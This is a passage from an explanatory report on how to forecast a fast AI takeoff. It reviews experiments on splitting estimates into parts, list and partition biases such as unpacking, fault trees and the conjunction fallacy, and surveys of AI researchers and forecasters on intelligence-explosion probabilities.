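| Bushels of wheat grown in the world per year | 4.2 billion | 45.7 | 6.9 |

Splitting improved five of the six estimates of large numbers, although the gains for shoes and trousers were small enough to be due to chance. It made three of the four estimates of small numbers worse.

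Estimating in parts worked badly for the number of Argentine immigrants. Participants who used this method had to start with the population of the United States and work down to a few thousand people, which introduced a very large number into a problem that didn't have one. Each part was about as uncertain as the answer, and the errors weren't independent. The 75th percentile was 10 times the 25th among direct estimates and nearly 140 times the 25th among estimates made in parts.

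MacGregor and Armstrong also asked people for the probability that their estimate was within 10% of the truth. Those who answered directly said 39% on average, but only 11% of their estimates were that close. Those who answered in parts said 33% on average, and 9% of their estimates were that close. Splitting the problem made people a little less overconfident, perhaps because they saw from the extra work how hard it was, but it didn't bring more of their estimates within 10%.

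Henrion, Fischer and Mullin (1993), in *Divide and conquer*, found no significant gain from estimating in parts. They asked participants for whole probability distributions, which might include a value that the true answer had only a 1% chance of exceeding. Some participants judged the quantity directly, some used a breakdown supplied by the experimenters, and some devised their own. Neither kind of breakdown significantly improved the middle estimates or the calibration of the distributions, meaning how well the stated probabilities matched how often the true answers fell in the stated ranges. Direct estimates tended to be too low, while estimates made with either breakdown tended to be too high.

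According to MacGregor and Armstrong, the participants in that study said the parts were easier to estimate than the whole. So splitting a question into parts that feel easier is not enough to make the estimate more accurate. The choice of questions may explain some of the difference between the experiments, and MacGregor and Armstrong say they don't know how much their own choice affected their results. They cite a study by Hora, Dodd and Hora (1993) as consistent with theirs. In it, splitting gave more accurate estimates of three quantities of at least eight digits, such as the 1986 sales of a drugstore chain in Hawaii.

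Green, Graefe and Armstrong (2010), in *Forecasting Principles*, report from MacGregor's 2001 review that splitting an estimate into parts reduced error by 42% when uncertainty was high, across 15 tests from three studies. The people who gained in these experiments were uncertain about the size of a number, often by a factor of ten or more, and knew something about its parts. High uncertainty about takeoff is therefore not enough reason to expect a similar gain.

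### Experiments with probabilities

In *The Reliability of Subjective Probabilities Obtained Through Decomposition*, Ravinder, Kleinmuntz and Dyer (1988) mathematically analysed estimates built from parts whose answers are probabilities. They treated a stated probability as an underlying judgement plus some random error, much as psychologists treat a test score. For example, a person asked the same question on two days might say 40% and then 50% without having learned anything. The researchers used the properties of the parts to work out how much random error the combined estimate would contain, and compared it with the error in a direct answer.

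The simplest split of this kind asks for a probability under two opposite suppositions and takes a weighted average:

P(A) = P(A given B) × P(B) + P(A given not B) × P(not B).

Suppose the forecaster gives a 70% chance that AI fully automates AI research by some date. She gives takeoff a 50% chance if it does and 10% if it doesn't. Her overall probability is 0.50 × 0.70 + 0.10 × 0.30, or 38%. If each of her three estimates has an independent random error of 10 points, the result has an error of about 8.6 points. Averaging the two conditional estimates reduces random errors, whereas adding up probabilities for separate pathways accumulates them. Averaging doesn't reduce a shared bias, so if she overestimates the chance of takeoff by 10 points in both cases, the result is also 10 points too high.

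Kleinmuntz, Fennema and Peecher (1996), in *Conditioned assessment of subjective probabilities*, tested this method in two experiments. Graduate business students gave probabilities for 32 general knowledge questions, sometimes directly and sometimes by conditioning on a related event. They answered more than once to show how much their answers varied. The conditioned answers varied less and were more accurate, as measured by the squared gap between the stated probability and the truth.

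This is encouraging for splitting an estimate by asking "what if AI automates all of AI research?" It is weaker support for splitting by pathway, which adds up probabilities, and it does not show that people can forecast well by multiplying probabilities along a long chain of conditions. *The Evidence for Question Decomposition is Weak*, an online literature review, looked for evidence about such chains in forecasts of yes-or-no events and found little that applied. It quotes a 2006 survey by Lawrence and colleagues, who were surprised by how few researchers had compared forecasts made in parts with a control group in the previous 25 years. Most of the successes in that survey involved series of data such as sales figures, where forecasters did better if they estimated the trend and the seasonal pattern separately. The survey also cites a warning from Goodwin and Wright that splitting can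 reduce accuracy if the parts are less familiar than the whole, or if answering many questions tires people.

A reader of the review also pointed out that people who answer in parts usually think for longer, so any gain in accuracy might come from the extra thought. An experiment would have to give both groups the same amount of time to rule this out.

### The multiple-stage fallacy

Eliezer Yudkowsky has argued that forecasting with a chain of conditions is worse than useless. His case, set out in Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy*, starts from a forecast by the statistician Nate Silver. In August 2015, Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican nomination. He gave Trump at most a 50% chance at each, and so at most about 2% overall. By late March 2016, Trump had survived four of them. On Silver's numbers, he then had at most a 25% chance of surviving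 the other two, but prediction markets put his chance at 75%.

Yudkowsky thinks several mistakes tend to occur together in forecasts like this:

- The forecaster may multiply unconditional probabilities. The number for stage five should describe a world in which Trump has already survived the first four, and in that world Silver's view of the race would have been badly wrong.
- Even a forecaster who knows this may not adjust enough, because imagining a surprise changes people's minds less than living through one.
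- She may treat a stage as necessary when it isn't. Trump won enough delegates to avoid the contested convention that Silver had listed as stage six.
- People prefer probabilities near the middle of the range. To reach 90% overall with ten stages, she would have to give each one about 99%, which feels reckless. A sceptic can exploit this by listing more stages.

Yudkowsky calls the approach "a doomed methodology" and says he has never used it.

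The mistake about conditional probabilities can make an estimate several times too low. Suppose a forecaster gives equal weight to two views of a six-stage process. On one view, each stage has a 90% chance of success, and on the other, 30%. Any single stage then seems to have a 60% chance, and multiplying six of these gives about 5%. But each success is evidence for the optimistic view. Given that all the earlier stages have succeeded, the probabilities for the six stages are 60%, 75%, 84%, 88%, 89% and 90%, and their product is 27%. Multiplying is correct if she uses these conditional probabilities, but few people asked about stage five would think to raise their estimate from 60% to 89%.

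Silver's forecast is only one case, and it is imperfect evidence. In March, market traders knew that Trump had survived four stages, but they could also see polls, delegate counts and which rivals remained. Arbital accepts that a low probability may have been reasonable in August.

Yudkowsky's other example was the blogger Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the chance that cryonics (freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them) would work for him. In *Multiple Stage Fallacy*, Kaufman, writing as jefftk (2016), replied that he had avoided most of these mistakes. He had made each probability conditional on everything earlier having gone right. He had also looked for other routes, and gave one of them, repairing the frozen body instead of scanning the brain into a computer, less than a 0.1% chance. He said he wasn't looking for an excuse, because he wanted cryonics to work and, before building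 the model, had chosen the probability at which he would sign up.

Kaufman conceded that it is hard to imagine a surprising event as fully as if it had happened, and considered this a reason to take such forecasts less seriously. He also conceded that the first version of his model had so many "other" ways to fail that they added up to 75%.

He argued for the method by saying that businesses make estimates like this all the time. To predict how many visitors to a website will buy something, they estimate the fraction who get through each step and multiply. He says this works much better than guessing the final figure. But a business can count how many visitors got through each step last month and check whether people who complete one step are unusually likely to complete the next. Forecasters have neither kind of data for takeoff, so the example shows that multiplying can work when the conditional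 probabilities have been measured, but not that people can estimate them well without data.

For pathways, the same habits push the total up. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes this problem. If any one of several events would be enough, a forecaster who slightly overestimates each of them can make the result look likely. Suppose she lists ten minor routes to takeoff, and each should get a probability of 0.2%, for a total of 2%. If 2% is the smallest number she feels comfortable writing down, her total will be 20%. Critics of takeoff arguments should watch for long lists of routes as carefully as supporters watch for long lists of stages. A list can also change people's answers even when nobody is trying to exploit it.

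### How much of this applies to takeoff?

The experiments provide only indirect evidence about takeoff, but they suggest conditions to check. According to MacGregor and Armstrong, splitting a forecast should help when the whole is hard to estimate, the parts are relatively easier, and the errors in the parts aren't strongly correlated.

Takeoff certainly meets the condition about difficulty. It probably doesn't meet the one about correlated errors, at least for software and hardware, because many of the same doubts affect both. We don't know how strong the correlation is, but it wouldn't have to be very strong to remove the advantage of splitting the forecast in the four-pathway example.

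The parts of a forecast may be no easier to estimate than the whole. "What is the chance that software is the main cause of a fast takeoff?" isn't obviously easier than "What is the chance of a fast takeoff?" It contains the original question and adds a difficult one about causes. The students who estimated film sales had easier parts, because they knew roughly how many people lived in the country and how many of their friends had cameras. The nearest equivalents for takeoff are measurable quantities, such as how long a training run takes or how fast algorithms are improving. So the experiments support building a forecast from those quantities more than dividing it among four technologies.

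Building from quantities has its own weakness, because these estimates usually involve multiplication, which combines the errors in each quantity. Forethought's median of 1.2 for r, the return to research effort, came from applying four multipliers in turn and then subtracting 0.5. If each multiplier has an independent typical error of 20%, the four together are typically off by about 40%, so r could easily be anywhere from 0.7 to 1.9, a range that includes the threshold for acceleration. If all four are 20% too high, the corrected value is about 0.3.

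The gains are also unlikely to be as large for takeoff forecasts. People who guessed the number of car accidents were wrong by a factor of 93, which left a lot of room for improvement. If the right probability of takeoff is 40%, nobody can overestimate it by more than a factor of 2.5. A probability of 40% resembles the small, manageable numbers for which splitting the estimate often did harm. The 1% estimates for biotechnology and nanotechnology are closer to the extreme values where splitting helped, so a forecaster might learn something by breaking them into steps. But they contribute so little to the total that even a large improvement would hardly change it.

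Most of the experiments also used multiplication or conditional probabilities, whereas a forecast by main cause adds probabilities. Green and colleagues use the term "segmentation" for a split into separate groups, and mention three studies in which it improved accuracy. In all three, however, the forecasters applied statistical methods to past data for each segment. An airline has such data for business and leisure travel, but there are none for software and hardware takeoffs.

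Researchers could get closer to an answer by testing the method on ordinary events with several possible causes, such as a government falling within a year through an election, a resignation or a lost vote. One group of forecasters would give a single probability and another would give one for each cause. *The Evidence for Question Decomposition is Weak* suggests a similar test for chains of conditions, in which four people would make 70 forecasts in total, spending 20 minutes on each and choosing at random whether to split the question. This would take each person less than six hours, but the test might be too small. If individual scores on a scoring rule from 0 to 1 typically differ from the average by 0.2, the comparison would have a standard error of about 0.05 and could easily miss a real improvement of 0.025.

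Until someone runs such tests, a forecaster can estimate takeoff directly, estimate it again from the parts, and average the results. If the direct estimate has a typical error of 15 points, the estimate from the parts has one of 16, and those errors correlate at 0.5, the average has a typical error of about 13. Averaging is especially useful if the two methods are biased in opposite directions, as Henrion and colleagues found for almanac quantities. People already seem to do something similar. MacGregor and Armstrong cite an earlier study in which people who had estimated a quantity by different methods usually settled on a value in between.

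Averaging a direct estimate with one built from parts helps only to the extent that their errors differ. The Uncertain Future warns its users that people's guesses drift towards any number they have seen recently. A forecaster should therefore write down her direct estimate before she looks at the list of pathways, then wait a while before estimating the parts, so that she doesn't adjust them until they add up to the first number.

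## How does the list of pathways change the probabilities people give?

Anyone who forecasts takeoff in parts needs a list of pathways, and no list will name every cause. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Fault Trees*, tested whether people allow for what such a list leaves out. They showed people a diagram of the reasons a car might fail to start and asked how many of every 100 failures each reason caused. The full diagram had six named branches (battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition system, engine and mischief) and a seventh for all other problems. Some people saw a version with only three of the six named branches. Both versions came with a warning that the named categories probably didn't cover every possibility.

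People who fully allowed for the missing branches would have moved those branches' entire share to "all other problems". *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) gives the average answers of college students and of professional mechanics with about 15 years' experience.

| Group | Missing branches | "Other" on the full list | What "other" should have become | What it became | Part of the missing share that moved to "other" |
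| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Students | Starting, ignition, mischief | 7.8% | 46.8% | 14.0% | 16% |
| Students | Battery, fuel, engine | 7.8% | 61.1% | 22.7% | 28% |
| Mechanics | Starting, ignition, mischief | 6.0% | 44.1% | 21.5% | 41% |

People assigned the rest to the branches they could still see. For example, students who saw the first shortened list blamed the battery for 43% of failures, compared with 26% among those who saw the full list. Slovic and colleagues describe the mechanics as almost as insensitive to the missing branches as the students. The last column suggests the mechanics did somewhat better, though only 29 took part. *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* reports a similar pattern in a later experiment, where people who knew more about the subject were less biased but still didn't adjust enough.

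In the first study, the answers had to add up to 100, so people had to give the removed items' share to the items that remained. In a second study, people who saw a shortened list also judged starting failures less likely overall.

A list of takeoff pathways could go wrong in both ways. The forecaster whose main-cause probabilities added up to 40% gave 10% to hardware and 3% to "other". If an organiser left hardware off the list, her "other" row should rise to 13%. If she moved only 16% of the missing probability there, as the first group of students did, the row would rise to 4.6%. Her total would then fall from 40% to about 32%, provided she left the other rows alone. At the mechanics' rate, it would fall to about 34%. Nobody knows whether rates for car trouble apply to takeoff, where forecasters lack the experience that mechanics have with cars that won't start.

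Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three explanations. People may fail to think of the missing causes (availability), they may be unsure which branch a cause belongs to (ambiguity), or they may trust whoever made the list to have included everything important (credibility). Availability mattered most, and ambiguity also contributed.

In takeoff forecasts, the hardware and nanotechnology pathways overlap, so people could reasonably count some nanotechnology scenarios as hardware. If an organiser removes nanotechnology from the list and the probability given to hardware rises, they can't tell whether people forgot about nanotechnology or counted it as hardware.

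### Why does naming the parts raise the total?

Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler proposed a general explanation in *Support Theory* (1994). On their account, people assign probabilities to descriptions of events, so two descriptions of the same event can get different numbers. Each description has a certain amount of support, which is how strong the evidence for it seems to the person judging it. The judged probability of A rather than B is

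P(A rather than B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B)),

where s is support. Naming the parts of an event usually increases its support, because it reminds people of possibilities they had overlooked or makes those possibilities more prominent. If A consists of two exclusive parts, A₁ and A₂, then

s(A) ≤ s(A₁ or A₂) ≤ s(A₁) + s(A₂).

The left term is the support for a plain description, such as "a fast takeoff". The middle term applies when a single question names the parts, and the right term applies when people judge each part separately. The 1994 theory treated the middle and right terms as equal. In 1997, Yuval Rottenstreich and Tversky allowed the right term to be larger, after finding that separate judgements could add up to a higher probability than a single judgement of the same named parts.

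Suppose a forecaster's support is 3 for takeoff and 7 for no takeoff, so she puts takeoff at 30%. The wording of the question can change her answer even if she learns nothing new about AI. If naming four pathways raises her support for takeoff to 5, her answer becomes 5/12, or 42%. If the question instead names several ways for takeoff not to happen, and this raises her support for no takeoff to 10, her answer becomes 3/13, or 23%.

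This change is called the unpacking effect, and it can be large. In one of Tversky and Koehler's experiments, people gave a 58% chance that a randomly chosen death had a natural cause. Other people judged heart disease, cancer and all other natural causes separately, and their estimates of 22%, 18% and 33% add up to 73%. Experts show the effect too. In 1995, Donald Redelmeier and colleagues found that doctors gave the same set of possible diagnoses a higher total probability when the list named more of them.

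### Can naming pathways lower the total?

*Typical versus atypical unpacking and superadditive probability judgment* (Sloman, Rottenstreich and colleagues, 2004) reports cases that support theory doesn't explain. Naming typical examples of an event in its description didn't change the probability people gave it, but naming untypical examples lowered it. An earlier experiment had found the same effect with causes of death. Students thought "death from a natural cause" more likely than "death from asthma, the flu, or some other natural cause", though the two phrases cover the same deaths. The longer phrase may have led them to think mainly of asthma and flu instead of heart disease and cancer.

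Biotechnology and nanotechnology are probably atypical examples, like asthma and flu. Most people who think about takeoff today picture AI systems improving software, so they might give a lower probability to "a takeoff driven by embryo selection, molecular manufacturing or any other cause" than to takeoff alone. Naming software might make no difference, because people would have thought of it anyway. But what counts as typical depends on who answers. Someone who learned about takeoff from Yudkowsky's 2008 story of mail-order proteins might think of nanotechnology first.

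The result also depends on whether the forecaster gives one number or several. Sloman and colleagues' finding is about a single judgement of a description that includes examples. In a forecast by pathway, the forecaster gives each technology its own probability. Even a technology that seems very unlikely to lead to takeoff gets a number above zero, so adding biotechnology and nanotechnology would more likely raise the total than lower it.

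Probabilities judged separately can occasionally add up to too little. Support theory implies that the judged probabilities of two possibilities sum to 100% when there are no others, but *A note on superadditive probability judgment*, by Macchi, Osherson and Krantz, reports exceptions. For example, when some people judge how likely it is that alcohol freezes at a lower temperature than petrol, and others judge the reverse, their average answers add up to less than 100%. Most people know little about either liquid, so they find little evidence for whichever claim they are given. A specialist in algorithms might give nanotechnology too low a probability for the same reason if she had to judge it alone.

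### The pull towards equal shares

Someone who knows nothing about the five categories on a list might reasonably give each one 20%. Craig Fox and Robert Clemen argue in *Subjective probability assessment in decision analysis* that people start from equal shares like these even when they know something about the categories, and then don't adjust far enough. The probabilities people give therefore depend on how the list divides up the possibilities, which is called partition dependence.

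A simple model gives equal shares a weight *w* and the person's own belief the remaining weight:

stated probability = (1 − w) × belief + w × equal share.

Suppose an expert believes takeoff has a 20% chance, but her answers give 30% weight to an equal split among the listed categories. If the question is "takeoff or no takeoff?", the equal share is 50%, and she says 0.7 × 20 + 0.3 × 50 = 29%. If the list has four pathways and "no takeoff", four of the five categories are kinds of takeoff, so their equal shares total 80%. Her answers for the four then add up to 0.7 × 20 + 0.3 × 80 = 38%. With eight pathways, they would add up to 41%.

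Each row shows how the method of asking affects her answer. The third column is for a forecaster who gives the total first and then divides it among the pathways.

| | Her belief | All five categories at once | Total first, then shares |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Software | 14% | 15.8% | 16.4% |
| Hardware | 4% | 8.8% | 6.2% |
| Biotechnology | 1% | 6.7% | 3.2% |
| Nanotechnology | 1% | 6.7% | 3.2% |
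| Any takeoff | 20% | 38% | 29% |
| No takeoff | 80% | 62% | 71% |

The bias barely affects her probability for software, but it makes her probabilities for biotechnology and nanotechnology nearly seven times too high when she judges all five categories at once. If a survey reports a 6% chance of a nanotechnology takeoff, that figure may therefore be due almost entirely to the number of categories it listed.

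Splitting a category raises its total in the same way. If the list split hardware into chip technology and chip production, as Davidson and colleagues do, hardware would have two of six categories instead of one of five, and her combined answer for it would rise from 8.8% to 12.8%. Fischhoff and colleagues found the same effect with cars, where people judged a branch more important when it appeared as two.

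The pull towards equal shares can't fully explain the fault-tree results, however. On the full list, "other" and the three branches that the shortened list left out made up four of seven categories, or 57%. On the shortened list, "other" was one of four, or 25%. Even if every student had given equal shares, the difference would have been only 32 points, but the actual differences were 33 and 38 points. Some students must also have forgotten about the missing causes, which fits Russo and Kolzow's finding about availability.

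#### How strong is the pull?

The 30% weight in the example is invented, but a recent experiment gives some idea of what weight is realistic. In *Revisiting Partition Priming in judgment under uncertainty*, Ding and Feldman used 603 American participants to repeat most of a 2003 study by Fox and Rottenstreich. The original study varied how many categories people had in mind by changing only the wording of a question. "Will Sunday be hotter than every other day next week?" suggests two possibilities, yes and no, while "Will the hottest day next week be Sunday?" suggests seven, one for each day.

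The median answer was 24% with the first wording and 15% with the second. In another question, people read part of a recommendation letter and judged how likely a candidate was to get a job. The median was 70% when the wording suggested two possibilities and 50% when it suggested ten, so the effect remained even when people had some relevant information. But the wording made no clear difference on a business question with 30 possible answers.

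If we assume the wording changed everybody's starting point, we can calculate the weight from the average answers. For the job candidate, the averages differ by 12.4 points (59.9% and 47.5%) and the equal shares by 40 points (50% and 10%), which implies a weight of 31%. The same calculation gives 15% for the question about Sunday, 47% for another weather question, and less than 10% for the sports and business questions. The invented weight is therefore plausible, but a forecaster can't assume it applies to her. A printed list might also have a stronger effect than a small change in wording.

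Ding and Feldman found no effect of wording on decisions. About 21% of people chose a risky bet when its wording suggested two possibilities, and about 24% when it suggested many. In the original study, the figures were 23% and 11%. People may therefore state a biased probability without acting on it. But a funder who puts the stated probabilities straight into a budget formula would still carry any bias into the budget.

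### When a story seems likelier than takeoff itself

A vivid description can make one pathway seem more probable than takeoff from any cause. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman called this type of mistake the conjunction fallacy, because a conjunction ("A and B") can't be more probable than A alone. In 1982, they asked professional forecasters at a conference for the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations during 1983. The typical answer was 0.14%. They asked other forecasters there for the chance of both a Soviet invasion of Poland and the same suspension of relations. The typical answer was 0.47%, over three times as high, even though an invasion was only one of the events that might lead to a suspension.

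The invasion gave forecasters a reason for the suspension that they might not have thought of themselves, and a pathway story can do the same for takeoff. "An AI designs a molecular factory, fills a desert with computers and becomes superintelligent within a month" includes a cause and a sequence of events, while "A fast takeoff happens" includes neither. A forecaster who can't immediately think of a route to a fast takeoff may give it a low probability. If she is asked only one of the two questions, she is unlikely to notice that she would rate the story as more likely than a fast takeoff of any kind.

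The unpacking effect makes the pathways' probabilities add up to more than the probability of takeoff. The same forecast can also show the conjunction fallacy, in which a single pathway gets a higher probability than takeoff itself. If a forecaster gives a dramatic story of takeoff through nanotechnology 12% and later gives takeoff by any pathway 10%, her forecast is incoherent, whatever probabilities she gives the other pathways.

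People can overestimate how common dramatic causes are, even without a story. Slovic and colleagues describe a study in which people estimated how many Americans died each year from 41 causes. Participants judged tornadoes slightly deadlier than asthma, though asthma killed about 19 times as many people. Among the takeoff pathways, self-replicating machines are similarly more memorable than a gradual fall in the cost of training a model, but that isn't evidence that they are more likely to drive a takeoff.

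Publicity may have the same effect. Slovic and colleagues mention biologists who raised a remote risk from genetically engineered organisms and came to regret it when public debate treated the danger as real. Rayhawk and colleagues note that Ray Kurzweil's 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near* makes specific predictions about when AI will reach various stages but attaches no probabilities to them. Without probabilities, readers can't tell whether a detailed story is meant as the most likely future or one of many.

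An organiser can reduce this problem by describing every pathway at about the same length and in the same detail. If software gets one dry line and nanotechnology gets a paragraph about bedrock turning into computers, the probabilities people give will partly reflect how the pathways were described.

### What can a forecaster do about it?

**Asking for the total first** keeps the list of pathways from affecting it. In the worked example, this lowered the stated chance of takeoff from 38% to 29%. The estimate stayed above 20% because "takeoff or no takeoff" is also a list, with an equal share of 50%. The forecaster can then divide the total among the pathways, so that the parts add up to it. This also reduced the error for the least likely pathways, but biotechnology and nanotechnology were still about three times too high. The calculation assumes the same 30% weight at both steps, and an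 experiment would have to check that.

If people mainly forget causes that aren't on the list, a forecaster should also write down any others she can think of before she fills in the "other" row. She shouldn't give each one its own row, though, because that would again pull her probabilities towards equal shares.

**Using several lists** shows how much the answers depend on the list. An organiser could randomly split people into three groups and give the first the two-way question, the second the four pathways, and the third a list that keeps takeoff as one category but names four ways it might not happen. If all three groups give about the same total probability of takeoff, the list probably doesn't matter much. In the worked example, the totals would be 29%, 38% and 20%.

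Averaging the answers from different lists only partly corrects the bias. The average of the second and third lists is 29%, the same as for the two-way question. Balancing the lists removes the advantage that one side gets from having more categories, but still leaves a pull towards 50%. The third list gives exactly the right answer in this example only because takeoff has one of five equal shares and the forecaster's belief happens to be 20%.

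**Reconciling the parts and the whole** means rechecking the numbers when they disagree. Suppose the forecaster gives takeoff a 29% probability, but her pathways add up to 38%. The quick fix of multiplying each pathway by 29/38 makes the forecast coherent. But it leaves biotechnology and nanotechnology at 5.1%, about five times what she believes, and lowers software to 12.1%, less than she believes.

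She would do better to compare the rows with each other. Her original answers make nanotechnology 42% as likely as software to be the main cause, but she thinks it is about 7% as likely. She may not have noticed that her answers implied this. Once she does, she can correct the rows that are most wrong instead of reducing all of them equally.

**Correcting the answers mathematically** requires an estimate of how strong the pull toward equal shares is, and in the simple model two lists are enough to calculate it. When the list changes from two categories to five, the equal share for takeoff rises by 30 points (from 50% to 80%) and her answer rises by 9 (from 29% to 38%). The weight on the equal share is therefore 9/30, or 30%, and her belief is (29 − 0.3 × 50)/0.7, or 20%. *Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables* develops a related model that also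 combines support for an event with a prior belief that all the categories are equally likely. It is for quantities that can take any value in a range, so it would suit a forecast of *when* takeoff happens better than a list of causes.

The correction is very sensitive to small changes in the answers. If she had said 41% instead of 38%, the same formula would give a weight of 40% and a belief of 15%. If she had said 35%, it would give a weight of 20% and a belief of about 24%. People's answers easily vary by three points from one day to the next, so the method suits the average answers of large groups better than those of one person. It also assumes that the list affects her only by pulling her answers toward equal shares. If the list reminded her of a pathway she had overlooked, part of the increase is a real improvement in her forecast, and the formula would remove it.

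Giving a range instead of a single number doesn't solve the problem either. *Partition priming in judgments of imprecise probabilities* reports two studies in which people gave lower and upper probabilities, and these also depended on the number of categories. A forecaster who says "between 3% and 10%" for nanotechnology may be honestly uncertain but have built that range around a number that came mostly from the list.

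## What have experts said about takeoff, and how far can the answers be relied on?

A forecaster can compare her probabilities with those of experts. In several surveys since 2012, AI researchers or skilled forecasters have estimated how fast AI would improve once it reached roughly human level.

### Surveys of AI researchers since 2012

For *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Müller and Bostrom ran a survey between November 2012 and May 2013. They defined high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) as a system that can "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". Respondents had to assume that HLMI would exist at some point, and gave the probability of "machine intelligence that greatly surpasses the performance of every human in most professions" within two years and within 30 years of that point.

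| Group | Replies | Response rate | Median, within 2 years | Median, within 30 years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 | 49% | 10% | 60% |
| Conferences on artificial general intelligence | 72 | 65% | 15% | 90% |
| Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 26 | 10% | 5% | 55% |
| 100 most cited authors in AI | 29 | 29% | 5% | 50% |
| All | 170 | 31% | 10% | 75% |

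Participants from the artificial general intelligence conferences expected the fastest progress and supplied 42% of the replies. *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) criticises the sample for this, since specialists in general intelligence may be predisposed to expect it early. The four groups' medians for 30 years average only 64%.

AI Impacts has run four surveys of researchers who publish at leading AI conferences and in leading journals. Its definition of HLMI is much stricter, because unaided machines must do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) describes the third survey, from autumn 2023. That survey had 2,778 respondents, 15% of the people contacted, but only about 300 answered each question about an intelligence explosion.

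One question asked respondents how likely this argument was to be "broadly correct": if AI systems do nearly all research and development, the resulting feedback loop could make technological progress more than ten times as fast in under five years. Two further questions asked for the probability of explosive technological progress, and of AI vastly better than humans, within two years and within 30 years of HLMI.

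| Median answer | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The argument is broadly correct | 41–60% | 41–60% | 41–60% |
| Explosive progress within 2 years of HLMI | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Explosive progress within 30 years | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| AI vastly better than humans within 2 years | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| AI vastly better than humans within 30 years | 50% | 60% | 60% |

These medians hardly moved in seven years, while the date by which respondents gave HLMI a 50% chance moved from 2061 to 2047. Researchers may think that the timing of HLMI has little to do with what happens next. But people without a firm opinion also tend to pick round numbers like 10% and 20%, and would keep picking them whatever happened in AI. Respondents also disagreed widely. In the first survey, reported in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the middle half of answers on explosive progress within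 two years ran from 5% to 50%.

AI Impacts collected answers for its fourth survey in December 2024 and published them in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on a Hungarian business news site, reports that 2,052 of 19,874 invitations (10%) received a reply, and that 1,580 respondents remained after AI Impacts removed people it had invited by mistake. The forecast date for a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) had moved to 2042. The article gives no results on an intelligence explosion.

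### Newer forecasts and interviews

In a pilot survey published in August 2025, METR and the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make forecasts more accurate, asked a much more exact question. Participants gave the probability that effective compute would grow by at least as large a factor in some two-year period before 2029 as it did in the six years from 2018 through 2023. The median was 20% among eight AI forecasting specialists and 8% among ten "superforecasters", generalists with outstanding records in forecasting competitions (METR, *Forecasting impacts of AI acceleration*, 2025).

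The Forecasting Research Institute also runs a larger standing panel, whose members include AI scientists, industry leaders, economists and superforecasters. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) introduced the panel. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* covers a round from November and December 2025, which the institute designed around the idea that AI-driven research might lead to an explosion of capabilities.

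An earlier question to the panel described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030, and asked what share of panellists would say that reality had come closest to each. The average expert's answer for rapid progress was 23%. The report first presented this as a plain probability, and the institute corrected the wording after criticism, as a comment under Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* explains. Experts who give the same answer can hold very different views of how likely rapid progress is. An expert might answer 23% because they see a 23% chance of progress so rapid that every panellist would agree on it, or because they are certain that progress will be moderate but expect 23% of the panel to call it rapid anyway.

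Bouchard (2025), in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel"*, objected to using three set scenarios at all. Someone who expects less progress than the slow scenario describes, or a mixture of two scenarios, has no option that fits.

Interviews provide researchers' reasons rather than numerical estimates. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger invited 182 researchers and interviewed 25 of them in August and September 2025. Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Most expected AI to keep improving at programming and then gradually become a researcher. They disagreed about what would follow, and 16 expressed technical doubts about explosive growth. Eleven mentioned computing power as a possible limit, and five mentioned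 data. Fifteen distinguished between having ideas and carrying them out, and often expected the first to be harder for AI. A year earlier, eight researchers had told Owen much the same for *Automation of AI R&D* (2024).

### Did anyone ask about pathways?

Nobody seems to have asked experts for separate probabilities of takeoff through software, hardware, biotechnology and nanotechnology, though some surveys have asked similar questions.

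Müller and Bostrom asked which research approaches might contribute most to HLMI, and let respondents tick as many of 17 options as they liked. Cognitive science came first with 48%, followed by integrated cognitive architectures and algorithms from computational neuroscience with 42% each. Artificial neural networks got 40%, faster hardware 37%, large datasets 36% and brain emulation 29%. About a third of respondents ticked methods not yet known. These figures are shares of respondents, so they don't measure how likely anyone thought each approach was to work. They also concern only the route to HLMI, and a different technology might drive progress afterwards.

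In 2023, AI Impacts asked how much slower AI progress would have been over the previous decade with half as much of each of five inputs, taken separately. (For computing costs, the question was about prices falling half as far on a logarithmic scale.) Respondents thought that a smaller fall in the cost of computing would have slowed progress most, and that less researcher effort or less algorithmic progress would have slowed it least. The differences were fairly small, so they are only weak evidence that hardware mattered most. Grace and colleagues also suspect that some people misunderstood the question, because surprisingly many answered 0% or 100%.

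In *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019), about 51% of participants thought unlimited computing power would at least double the rate of progress in AI research. Almost half therefore expected less than a doubling, which would make a takeoff driven by hardware alone less likely.

METR's pilot comes closest to splitting forecasts by pathway. It covered the growth of effective compute as a whole and of its components. Both groups thought that a large acceleration in physical computing power was unlikely before 2029, and that improvements made to models after their initial training were the most likely component to accelerate. This suggests more confidence in software than in hardware over a few years. But the components aren't mutually exclusive, and the pilot didn't cover biotechnology or nanotechnology.

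The only published numbers by pathway are individual researchers' estimates for the feedback loops. The surveys can at most help a forecaster estimate the total probability, and she first has to work out which event each one covered.

### What counts as takeoff?

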